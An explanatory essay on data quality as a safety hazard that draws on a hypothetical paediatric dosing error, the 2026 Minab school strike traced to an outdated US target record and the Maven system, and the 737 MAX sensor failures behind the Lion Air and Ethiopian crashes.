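# Data quality as a safety problem for algorithmic and AI systems

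## How wrong data makes a working system fail

Data quality is the degree to which data are accurate, complete, current, consistent and traceable enough for a particular use. It becomes a safety problem when a system uses the data to act, or to advise someone who acts, and a mistake can hurt people.

In a hypothetical hospital, a program sets a child's dose of a drug at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A two-year-old weighs 12 kilograms and should receive 120 milligrams, but a nurse has typed the weight as 21. The program multiplies correctly and prescribes 210 milligrams, 75% too much. An engineer who searched the code would find no fault. Failures of this kind occur in military targeting, aviation, road transport, public benefits and, more recently, chatbots.

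### Fitness for a use

Whether data are good enough depends on what they are used for. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, surveyed people who use data and built a framework in which accuracy is only one part of quality. Data must also suit the task, and users must be able to access and understand them. When dosing a drug by weight, rounding to the nearest kilogram is accurate enough for a 70-kilogram adult, because it changes the dose by less than 1%, but it can change a 3-kilogram newborn's dose by 17%.

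The child's record can fail on any of five main dimensions. It lacks accuracy if the recorded weight is wrong, and completeness if nobody entered a drug allergy. It lacks currency, or is out of date, if it still says 12 kilograms, which was correct last year, but the child now weighs 15. It lacks consistency if one ward enters pounds where another enters kilograms. It lacks traceability if nobody can find out who weighed the child, when, and on which scale. The record of where data came from and what people or programs did to them is called their provenance.

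*Data Safety Guidance* (2026), a handbook from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British professional network, gives a longer list of 24 properties, including the order in which data arrives and whether there is too much of it. It describes the typical hazard as the loss of one of these properties, where what counts as a loss depends on how the data is used.

### Four places where data enter

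Training data are the examples from which a model learns before anyone uses it. Learning turns these examples into numerical settings inside the model, so correcting an error in the original file doesn't change the model until someone retrains it. The people who collect and label the examples have the best chance of noticing errors. Later tests often miss systematic labelling mistakes, according to Carnegie Mellon University's 2024 lecture *Data Quality*. One reason is that developers often take test examples from the same collection as the training data, so a model that has learned the wrong labels scores well.

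Reference data are stored records, such as maps, drug tables or registers, that a system looks up while it works. Until someone corrects an error in an entry, every lookup repeats it, sometimes in several systems that share one register. Out-of-date entries, such as those involved in the strike on a school in Minab, accumulate because nothing alerts anyone when the facts change. The keeper of the register could notice, but the people an entry describes often know of the change sooner and may have no way to see the entry.

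Live input reaches a system as it runs, from sensors, users or other systems. A single bad reading may last only a fraction of a second. A sensor fault, which is a defect, miscalibration or obstruction that causes false readings, lasts until someone clears or repairs it. Spoofing means sending a false signal that a receiver accepts as real, and its direct effect lasts about as long as the transmission. A pilot, driver or nurse can notice a false reading by comparing it with another instrument or with what they see, though they may have only seconds to do so.

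In retrieval, a system looks up documents when someone asks a question and gives them to a language model, an AI that produces text. A wrong document can sit in the collection for years before a question retrieves it, so the system may answer a thousand questions well and fail on the next. The person who asked can catch the error if the answer links to its source and they open the link. An AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and changing things outside itself, may act on the document before any person has read it.

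### Why a check for one cause misses another

Data can be wrong because of honest error, a sensor fault, unintended bias or deliberate manipulation. The NHS guide *Identifying adverse incidents for software as a medical device* gives the example of a user who enters a wrong value into a contraception app, relies on the output and becomes pregnant. It separately lists a cyberattack that corrupts patient data and leads to a wrong or delayed diagnosis. Both leave a false value in the software, but they need very different defences. The table applies the four causes to the invented dosing program.

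| Cause | What happens | A check that can catch it | What gets past that check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | A nurse types 120 for 12 | Reject any child's weight above 100 kg | 21 for 12 |
| Sensor fault | The scale reads 2 kg heavy | Weigh the child on a second scale | Two scales that a technician set with the same faulty test weight |
| Unintended bias | The hospital derived its dosing rule from older children only | Compare the children in the data with the children on the ward | One wrong entry in a well-balanced collection |
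| Manipulation | A thief raises recorded weights to obtain surplus drugs | Restrict and log who can edit weights | A false weight from someone with permission to edit |

Rejecting a weight above 100 kilograms is a plausibility check, which tests whether a value is possible or likely without knowing the true value. Such checks are easy to run but limited. Carnegie Mellon University calls conformity with a schema, the declared format of a data set, a "very low bar". A database can reject an employee record that names department 127 if no such department exists, but it will accept the record if the department exists and the employee works in a different one. Rules that compare two fields catch more errors. A weight of 21 kilograms is ordinary at six years old and very unlikely at two, so a check against age would have caught the nurse's slip. Repeated weighing would help if a scale's readings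 scatter around the true value, but not if the scale always reads 2 kilograms too heavy.

Data can be biased even when every record is true, because the fault lies in which records people collected or how they handled them. SCSC (2025), the previous edition of the guidance, says there is no perfect way to check for this within the system, though statistical and completeness checks may help.

Manipulated data are data that someone has falsified, planted or selected to change what a system does. Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that the trained model behaves as the manipulator wants. Designers of checks against accidental errors assume that errors are rare and aimless, but a manipulator can study the checks and choose values that pass them. The designers' assumption can also fail without an attacker. SCSC describes a data link between several safety-critical systems where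 a broken transmitter sent random noise. The receivers tested each message with error-detecting codes, but the designers had planned only for occasional errors. Several apparently valid messages got through every second, causing potentially lethal behaviour. As an illustration, a 16-bit code lets through about one random message in 65,536, which is negligible for a rare glitch, but at 200,000 random messages a second, about three get through each second.

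Defences against tampering do not catch every fault in data. A digital signature can show who sent a record and that nobody has altered it since, but it cannot reveal a typing error made before the record was signed. An error-detecting code does not help when a correct message arrives too late. CISA's *AI Data Security*, a guide that the US cybersecurity agency issued with American and foreign partners in May 2025, therefore covers more than attacks. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) lists the guide's three primary risks as weaknesses in the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift. Data drift is a change in incoming data that can happen without an attacker.

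### From source to harm

The wrong weight has to pass several people and programs before it hurts the child:

1. The scale shows 12 kilograms, which is correct.
2. The nurse types 21, and the range check accepts it.
3. The pharmacy's system copies the weight from the ward's record.
4. The program calculates 210 milligrams. A pharmacist compares the two systems, sees the same weight in both and approves the dose.
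5. A second nurse gives the drug. How badly the child suffers depends on how much of an overdose the drug allows.

The pharmacist's comparison could not catch the error because both systems got the weight from the same typed entry. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause makes several supposedly independent sources wrong together. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an age check stops 90% of wrong weights, the pharmacist stops 80% of the rest, and the second nurse stops half of what remains. Then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%, of the errors reach a patient. If the pharmacist only ever sees a copy of the same error, the hospital still counts three safeguards, but 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, of the errors reach a patient, so five times as many children receive a wrong dose.

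AI systems add steps between wrong data and the failure it causes. In *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System*, Lin and Zhang (2025) divide such systems into 11 layers, from hardware up to agents. They describe how an error in the data layer can damage a model, misdirect the application built on it and distort how agents coordinate, but they do not measure how often this happens.

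Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, reviewed 27 studies of AI in settings such as vehicles, sensor networks and industrial equipment, and found 16 recurring concerns about data. They class five as source quality: the origin of the data, whether anyone can trace their history, tampering, how people combined and curated the data sets, and the condition of the sensors. They class the other eleven as content quality, meaning whether the values, labels and coverage suit the task at that time. The two categories overlap because a fault in the source can also appear as a fault in the content. For example, a worn sensor produces inaccurate values, and whoever receives them may correct the values while the sensor continues to wear out.

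Many monitors compare new data with a baseline. If a worn sensor also supplied the baseline, its false readings look normal and the monitor raises no alarm. In a simulation of hydraulic monitoring that Gopinath and colleagues cite, sensor drift during successive rounds of training cut recall, the share of real cases that a model detects, from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the corrupted contributions from the model recovered much of the loss. Independent reference data, a second sensor or a provenance check can also keep false readings from passing as normal, although knowing where a value came from does not prove it correct.

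The evidence for the full path is limited. The review pieced it together from separate studies, none of which covered a system's whole life, and a single author did the screening and coding. The review is more reliable on what researchers have worked on. Eleven of the 27 studies deal with monitoring during operation, and only three with the integrity of training data or model updates. Only one reports telling a human operator that an input was unlike anything the model had learned, and none tested what operators do with such a warning. Most of the methods reject an input, switch to a fallback or retrain the model without telling anyone, so the people in steps 4 and 5 have little information to act on.

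### Likelihood and severity

In its simplest form, the risk of a failure is its likelihood multiplied by its severity, meaning how bad the harm is if the failure happens.

Suppose a film service and a hospital each act on a wrong record once in 1,000 decisions (all the numbers here are illustrative). The film service makes a million recommendations a day, so 1,000 of them are poor, and each wastes a few minutes of a viewer's time. The hospital gives 1,000 weight-based doses a day, so one is wrong. If one wrong dose in 50 causes a serious injury, the hospital seriously injures about seven patients a year. To reduce that to one injury in ten years, it would need an error rate of about one in 73,000. A film service has no reason to aim for that rate. For systems between these two extremes, how much checking is worthwhile depends on the cost of the check as well as the harm an error would cause.

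Safety engineers seldom have figures this neat, so they often use a risk matrix, a grid that scores hazards by likelihood and consequence. The matrix in the NHS's *Clinical Safety Case Report* scores them from 1 to 5. An almost certain minor harm and a catastrophe with a negligible chance of happening both score 3.

SCSC's 2025 edition uses a similar grid to set how much proof a data set needs, on a scale from 0 to 4. The level is at least 3 if an error could kill several people, even when the likelihood is low, and at most 1 if it could cause only minor injury to one or two people. Failure rates for data may not exist, so the guidance estimates likelihood from how directly an error would lead to an accident, how heavily the system relies on the data, and how easily people could prevent, detect or correct the error. An easy safeguard lowers the rating only if someone has put it in place.

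### Data as a hazard in its own right

After a December 2012 seminar titled "How to stop data causing harm", the club set up a working group, which published the first edition of SCSC's *Data Safety Guidance* (2014). The guidance grew out of the group's view, stated on SCSC's *Data Safety Initiative* page, that existing safety practices and standards do not deal with data sufficiently. An engineer can analyse every way the hardware and software might fail and still assume the data is correct.

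The 2026 edition makes data a "first-class citizen" of the analysis, but says that, strictly speaking, data "can neither cause nor prevent harm", because harm occurs only through a system that uses them. Analysts list the data that a system produces or consumes and ask what would happen if each item lost one of its properties, such as if the weight were late, missing or attached to the wrong child. They then set safety requirements for the dangerous cases and look for evidence that the system meets them. SCSC requires them to consider malicious data as well as mistakes, and to review the analysis whenever the data, the system or the use changes.

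Keeping a safety analysis up to date is harder for data than for software. Approved software may change only occasionally, and engineers can examine each change. Data may change by the minute, too often for anyone to redo the analysis each time. SCSC therefore suggests building the expectation of change into the original safety argument. The analysis can still be incomplete. In a 2020 hazard study, the team had covered the detection and rejection of bad data, but had not considered what the system would do if it kept rejecting data for a long time.

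## The Minab school strike and out-of-date target records

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The US military had the building on file as an Iranian naval facility. That classification was probably right when it was made, but the building had been a school for about ten years.

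Almost everything public about the target record comes from officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously, because the Pentagon has not released its own report. *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, in which The Jerusalem Post relays CNN's reporting, says that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections, although the investigation had been nearly complete for months (summarised in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). No release was publicly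 known by early December. By contrast, after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Defense Department accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

### The history of one record

*As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation published in The Philadelphia Inquirer four months after the strike, places the school inside the same walled compound as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building was part of the base until the Iranians fenced it off and converted it more than a decade ago. Satellite images show the change by 2016, according to an essay reposted by the Palestina Komitee, a Dutch campaign group.

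The change was easy to see. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Commercial images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting.

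In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool was not linked to the official database that the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database. The Los Angeles Times reported these details, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A US official similarly told AP that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the finding did not spread far enough between agencies and the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

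The New York Times reported that the imagery in use was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, some three years after the conversion and a year after the commercial image of the football pitch. If these reports are right, the image on file may already have shown a school. In that case, the label was out of date, because analysts had attached it before the conversion. A newer image would have helped only if someone had used it to check what the building was for.

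There were also more general warnings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, flagged long-standing deficiencies in the target database in 2020. Wes Bryant, who began working at a Pentagon office for civilian protection in 2024, told AP that staff there knew the no-strike list, the Pentagon's list of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, was out of date. Hegseth later cut the office, which stopped its work on updating the list. ИноСМИ's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation of a Wall Street Journal article, has a headline about a pre-strike warning to the Pentagon that its data were inaccurate. An alternative title on the same page mentions an analyst's overlooked remark, so this warning may be the 2019 note rather than a separate one.

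Bombs began falling on Tehran at around 9:40 on the morning of the strike. Teachers in Minab called parents to collect their children, but many pupils were still waiting when several munitions hit the compound, striking at least five buildings. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports, citing early findings obtained by the New York Times, that a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school. The missile probably hit its intended target, since people familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school building was on a US target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026).

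Al Jazeera raised the possibility that the strike was deliberate. In the newsletter *AI Realist*, msukhareva considers that possibility but argues that stale data was the cause. The Pentagon investigators' reported findings also point to stale data, though the evidence behind them is not yet public.

Counts of the dead differ:

| Who counted | Dead | Children among the dead |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, on the day | At least 108, probably an undercount | No figure |
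| Iranian state media | About 150 the next day, then 168; at least 175 in another report | "Many" |
| Minab's prosecutor, early April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts | 157 identified, up to 168 in all | 123 |

AP reported the hospital and Airwars figures, and DeCamp reported the prosecutor's. The prosecutor's total includes a teacher's unborn child and seven parents, whereas Airwars identified five parents. Several American publications repeated the figure of 175, which is above the Airwars range. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) gives at least 157 dead, including 120 schoolchildren. Airwars also estimates that between 95 and 111 people were injured. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet on the first day of the war, so outside researchers had to rely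 on open sources and people in contact with the families.

### The database and the checks that relied on it

The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official store of target intelligence. The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual input. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. When Bloomberg asked about these flaws, an agency spokesperson said in general terms that the assigned analysts work thoroughly.

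When records are updated by hand, a change on the ground reaches the database only if someone notices it, finds the matching record and enters the correction. The analyst in 2019 noticed the change and wrote it down, but the correction never reached the record. The agency plans to replace MIDB with an automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the move is years behind schedule. MARS would have helped in Minab only if it collected notes from the tool the analyst used and attached them to the right building.

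Targets in the database go through several checks before a strike. Albergotti's sources describe the compound as a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. It was probably on a list that the US has compiled over decades. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, maintains the list. Military lawyers examine it and would have removed the building if anyone had identified it as a school. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images.

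The comparison is the tool best suited to finding changes, but reviewers request it only after something has made them suspicious, and a reviewer with old information has little reason to be. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The lawyers had a similar problem. A naval facility is a lawful target in war, so a legal review that starts from the wrong label can reach the wrong answer without any legal mistake. If everyone relied on the same classification, their approvals were not independent checks on it.

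### How quickly records become wrong

A simple model shows why age matters. Suppose that 2% of sites change use each year (all the numbers in this example are invented). After one year 98% of the records are still right, after two years 0.98 × 0.98, or 96%, and after seven years about 87%. If changes happen steadily through the year at a rate *r*, the probability that a record is wrong after *t* years is:

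1 − e^(−*rt*)

The probability that a seven-year-old record is wrong is then 1 − e^(−0.14), or about 13%. A military with 1,000 such records would have about 130 wrong ones, without knowing which.

The time *t* is counted from when someone last established what the site was for. Looking at the same picture and approving it again does not make the record more likely to be right, even if the software then displays a new review date. The Minab label dated from before 2016, so it was at least ten years old at the time of the strike, which raises the probability to 18%.

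The model treats every site alike and assumes a constant rate. But a country may close a whole base at once, or move forces when it expects a war. Many changes, such as turning a barracks into a depot, also make no difference to civilians.

Analysts can seldom check every record, so the order in which they check them matters. Suppose planners intend to strike 1,000 sites, and 500 of the records are one year old, 300 are five years old and 200 are fifteen years old. About 90 of the records will be wrong. In each age group, one site in ten is close to homes, shops or schools. A mistaken strike would kill 50 civilians at one of these sites and one civilian at any other, so striking every site would kill about 533 civilians by mistake. The analysts have time to check 200 records, and every check is accurate.

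| Which 200 records they check | Wrong records found | Civilian deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A random selection | 18 | 107 |
| The oldest | 52 | 306 |
| All 100 near civilians, then the oldest of the rest | 35 | 477 |

Checking target records by age finds almost three times as many errors as checking them at random. Checking by consequence finds fewer errors than checking by age but prevents over 50% more deaths. It also doesn't require anyone to suspect a particular building, since a base on the edge of a town can be checked first because the town is nearby.

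Another option is to make each record expire unless someone confirms it every six months, much as publishers reissue aviation navigation data on a fixed cycle. Under the same assumptions, no more than 1% of records would be wrong at any time. For 1,000 targets, this would mean 2,000 checks a year to find about 20 changes, which is a lot of peacetime work for a list that the military may never use.

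### What Maven did with the records

The Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, is the Pentagon's main software for planning strikes. It combines satellite images, intercepted communications and sensor data, and lets staff take a target from first detection to the order to strike in one program. Albergotti reports that it shortens hours or days of work to minutes, and that it can suggest targets, rank them and help choose munitions. It also uses language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents.

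*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits Maven with helping the US strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. The Decoder states that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

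Speed of this kind affects the final review most. For example, 20 reviewers working 12 hours each have 240 hours in total, which allows 2.4 hours per target for 100 targets but only about 14 minutes per target for 1,000. But the Minab record had been wrong for about ten years, so staff had plenty of time to correct it before the war.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike changed during the year. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images, and had either missed public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database. In this account, AI was unlikely to make such an error because it can take in far more information than human analysts. The military was mostly using AI to find unknown or moving targets, and the base in Minab was a known, fixed target.

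In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had named overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and outdated images among the causes. DeCamp attributes these findings to Bloomberg. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng.com), some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information in the intelligence behind a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

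These accounts are largely compatible. The September findings could all be true even if no AI system mistook the school for a naval facility. People had made the wrong record and left it in place. The reported reliance on AI was a belief that the software would catch such records, which could have made staff less careful in their own checks. Wrongly believing that a safeguard exists can be worse than knowing there is none, because people may stop doing the work it was supposed to replace. But the March account went too far in dismissing AI as a factor. Woodcock and Dorsey think it is too narrow to ask only whether an AI system misidentified the school.

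Palantir's answer is reasonable on the facts about a building, since a software company cannot know what every site in Iran is for. It is weaker on the second point, because a program that combines many sources is well placed to show that they disagree, or that nobody has confirmed a record for ten years, even if it cannot tell which source is right. Whether the staff should have expected this depends on what Palantir and the Pentagon had told them. The company had taken credit for its effect on the war. Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026) reports that in March its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, predicted that people would remember the war as the first large combat operation "really driven, enhanced and made substantially more productive" by technology and AI. By November Palantir was emphasising the protection of civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New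 Pitch* (2026).

### Was it a failure of command?

Some critics think the attention to databases and software understates commanders' responsibility. Under US doctrine, a commander decides whether to strike and must distinguish military from civilian objects. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, the AI programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan: one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the Kabul strike of 2021. A former Pentagon official told AP that the Minab bombing followed naturally from cuts to the staff who worked on reducing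 civilian harm and from Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

The objection is strong on responsibility. Senior officials had reason to know that the database and the no-strike list were unreliable, and they could have ordered extra checks before the first day of a war that the US started. The Kabul strike also supports the objection. The US misidentified the people it killed there, so a disaster of this kind can happen without an old database entry.

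Command failure is less convincing as an alternative to the data-quality explanation. The only warning about this building was in a tool that commanders did not see, and there is no public evidence that anyone read it and went ahead anyway. The general warnings gave commanders a reason to check every old record but did not mention Minab. If commanders failed, it was by acting on doubtful data without finding out whether it was good enough for a decision to kill people. Even a better commander with the same database would have needed another source to discover the school.

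Target vetting is an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. One former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also carried out this vetting. The unreleased report may contain the answer. The case against commanders is very strong if they skipped vetting. If they ordered it and the vetting team approved the school, the main fault lies in the data and in how the team checked them.

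### Automatic checks against public maps

Some targeting experts propose that software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The idea is appealing because it draws on information outside the military's own records. An internet search could have revealed the school in Minab, and a program could run such searches for thousands of sites every night. The military could also compare satellite images of every target automatically, without waiting for a reviewer to suspect a problem.

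The main drawback is false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites. The software finds 8 of them but also flags a tenth of the other 990, perhaps because a real base has a school next door. Staff then have 107 alerts to check, of which 8 are correct. At half an hour each, this takes about 54 hours. That is easy in the months before a war but much harder on its first day, when tired staff may start to dismiss alerts because nearly all of them are false. The software also misses two civilian sites, and reviewers may trust those two target records more because it did not flag them.

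Public maps also contain errors. A new school may not appear for years, particularly in a poor or closed country, and an entry may mark the wrong corner of a large compound. An enemy could add a false clinic to protect a weapons store. A match should therefore lead to closer examination, not automatic removal from the target list. Treating a site's absence from the map as proof that it is military would be more dangerous, because it would put every unmapped school at risk.

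After the Los Angeles Times story, the Pentagon announced an initiative on agentic AI. Agents could in principle run comparisons like these continuously, but an agent that relied on an old target file would repeat the file's mistakes. The software making the comparison also needs a way to change the target record. If it stores its alert in a separate system, as the analyst did in 2019, planners will still see a naval facility. The military could block a strike until a named person had resolved the alert, but false alerts would then delay strikes on real military targets.

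## Sensor faults in the Boeing 737 MAX and in glucose monitors

The Minab target record was wrong for about ten years before anyone acted on it, but a faulty sensor can cause harm much sooner. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of takeoff after a sensor on each plane reported a false angle, killing 346 people. In November 2025 the medical company Abbott recalled glucose sensors that read too low, an error that can lead people with diabetes to skip insulin they need. In both cases a working sensor could have produced the same values, so the numbers themselves did not look wrong.

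### Angle of attack and MCAS

An aircraft's angle of attack is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. A larger angle gives more lift, up to a point. Beyond that point the aircraft stalls, meaning its wings lose lift and it starts to fall. The 737 MAX measures the angle with two small vanes, one on each side of the fuselage, which line up with the airflow like weathervanes.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. According to FAA (2020), the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft, this would have made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing therefore added flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It works only when the pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack is high, MCAS tilts the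 horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down, so the pilot has to pull harder on the column.

MCAS moves the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees per second. At low speed a single command could move it by 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds. Boeing's original limit was 0.6 degrees. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian account of the first crash, puts the stabiliser's full nose-down travel at 4.2 degrees. MCAS could reach that in two uncorrected commands under the new limit, compared with seven under the original.

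The software read only one of the two vanes on each flight. Each of the MAX's two flight control computers takes its angle from the vane on its own side. The computers alternate between flights, starting with the left one when the aircraft powers up. On the first flight of the day, a false value from the left vane could therefore trigger MCAS even if the right vane's value was correct.

### The replacement sensor

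In late October 2018, the captain's speed and altitude displays failed several times on a 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air. An engineer in Denpasar replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor on 28 October. Tests later showed that part of the old sensor became unreliable in the cold, so replacing it was the right remedy, but the new sensor read about 21 degrees too high.

KNKT believes the error most likely came from Xtra Aerospace, a Florida company that had repaired the sensor in November 2017. The company's test instrument had a switch for absolute or relative measurement but no written instructions for setting it. In relative mode, an instrument measures the change from a starting position, so a misaligned sensor can appear correct. If technicians left the switch in relative mode for the final test, the test would not have revealed the error. The FAA later revoked the company's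 repair certificate, but a representative told Aviation Today that this did not mean Xtra was responsible for the accident.

The manual requires a test after installation, which gave the engineer in Denpasar another chance to find the error. When Boeing and American investigators used the same method on a sensor they had deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees, the sensor failed the test. The engineer said the result had been satisfactory but had not recorded the values, and the photographs offered as proof showed a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had done the test properly.

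The replacement also made the fault harder to detect. The aircraft's computers had flagged the old sensor's signals as failed or out of range, but the new sensor was electrically sound. The FAA calls its output "valid erroneous" data. The electronics test the circuit, label the value valid and pass it on, even if the vane is bent or incorrectly set. At one point on the accident flight, the left vane read 18 degrees and the right one −3. Both angles are possible in flight, so a plausibility check on either value alone would have accepted it.

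### Lion Air 610

On the aircraft's next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column began to shake at takeoff, warning of a stall, and MCAS then repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS activated 12 times in the 3 minutes and 40 seconds the crew took to find the solution, a pair of switches that cut off the stabiliser's electric motor. It helped that the engineer had told the captain about the repair, and that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, warned them that the aircraft was diving.

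They landed safely, but the captain wrote in the report only that the speed and altitude displays disagreed and that a warning light had come on. The report left out the shaking column, the nose-down movements and the use of the switches. An engineer in Jakarta therefore cleaned the air-pressure lines that feed the displays, ran a test and released the aircraft with the faulty sensor still in place.

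Lion Air 610 took off the next morning. The flight recorder logged the 21-degree difference between the vanes during the takeoff roll, but no instrument showed it to the pilots. The false angle also distorted the captain's speed and altitude displays, so the crew faced several symptoms with no sign that they had one cause. About two minutes after takeoff the crew retracted the flaps, and MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The captain then had the flaps extended again, which happened to switch MCAS off. The pilots could not have known this, because Boeing had, with the FAA's agreement, left MCAS out of their manual and training. Less than three minutes later the crew retracted the flaps again, which allowed MCAS to reactivate.

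MCAS activated 26 times in the last six and a half minutes of the flight. The captain kept using the electric trim switch on his control wheel to move the stabiliser back, but this also reset MCAS, which could start again five seconds after he released the switch. He kept the aircraft under control until he asked the first officer to take over, without mentioning how much trimming it needed. The first officer trimmed too little. Within about a minute, the force on the column had passed 100 pounds, compared with a regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute. It crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

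An "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to alert pilots when readings from the two vanes differed. Boeing intended it for every MAX, but the software, written by another company, showed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack gauge. Lion Air had not chosen the gauge. Boeing had discovered the mistake after the MAX entered service, decided it did not affect safety and left the correction for a later software update.

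KNKT thinks the captain of the previous flight would most likely have reported such a message, which would have led the Jakarta engineer to a procedure for checking the sensor's values. The message might have helped the pilots less, because the old software could hide it below 400 feet and no procedure at the time linked a false angle to MCAS.

### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes using the cutout switches. It had studied the earlier Lion Air flight and concluded that "an average crew with no prior awareness could sort out the failure scenario". This was a lot to infer from one crew, especially one that had a third pilot and had discussed the repair with the engineer.

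The second crash happened four months later. The aviation safety site SKYbrary summarizes the official investigation in *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The left vane began giving false values ten seconds after the pilots raised the nose for takeoff, and four automatic nose-down commands followed. The crew only partly corrected the first two, then used the cutout switches, so the third had no effect. But the switches also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to raise the nose, leaving them with a hand-turned wheel that would have taken more force and time than they had.

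About two and a half minutes later the electric trim was working again, presumably because the pilots had switched it back on, and the fourth command moved the stabiliser. The aircraft hit the ground six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. Shortly before the crash, both pilots had identified the source of the bad data, calling out "left alpha vane", the name of the faulty sensor, but by then the aircraft was going too fast and its stabiliser was far out of position.

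The Ethiopian investigators gave MCAS and the false angle-of-attack reading as the probable cause. American and French investigators accepted that MCAS had started the emergency but thought that the crew could have recovered with more electric trim and less thrust. The engines stayed at takeoff power, which made the aircraft harder to control. The objection is reasonable for this flight, but it is a weak defense of the design, because only one of the three crews that faced a false angle and repeated MCAS commands recovered. Three flights are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that Boeing could not count on nearly every crew responding correctly.

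### Why Boeing accepted one sensor

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure by its severity, and the rating determines how rare the failure must be. KNKT gives the limit for a "major" failure as one in 100,000 flight hours and for a "hazardous" one as one in 10 million. Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major, so it did not have to carry out two more detailed analyses that might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor.

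KNKT estimated the sensor's failure rate from the MAX fleet's first 500,000 flight hours. Each aircraft has two sensors, so this was one failure in a million sensor-hours. That rate easily meets the limit for a major failure but is ten times too high for a hazardous one. A single failure is weak evidence for a rate, though. Across all 737s, Boeing counted 25 false stall warnings, mostly from these sensors, in more than 240 million flight hours, or about one per 10 million hours. By that measure, one sensor comes close to meeting even the limit for a hazardous failure. The larger mistake was therefore misjudging how severe a failure could be, since one that can destroy the aircraft has to be rarer still.

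Following FAA guidance, Boeing based the severity rating on the assumption that pilots would react within three seconds and then trim away the force on the column. MCAS moves the stabiliser by only 0.81 degrees in three seconds. The Lion Air captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds, but he first used the trim switch after ten seconds, when MCAS had finished its command.

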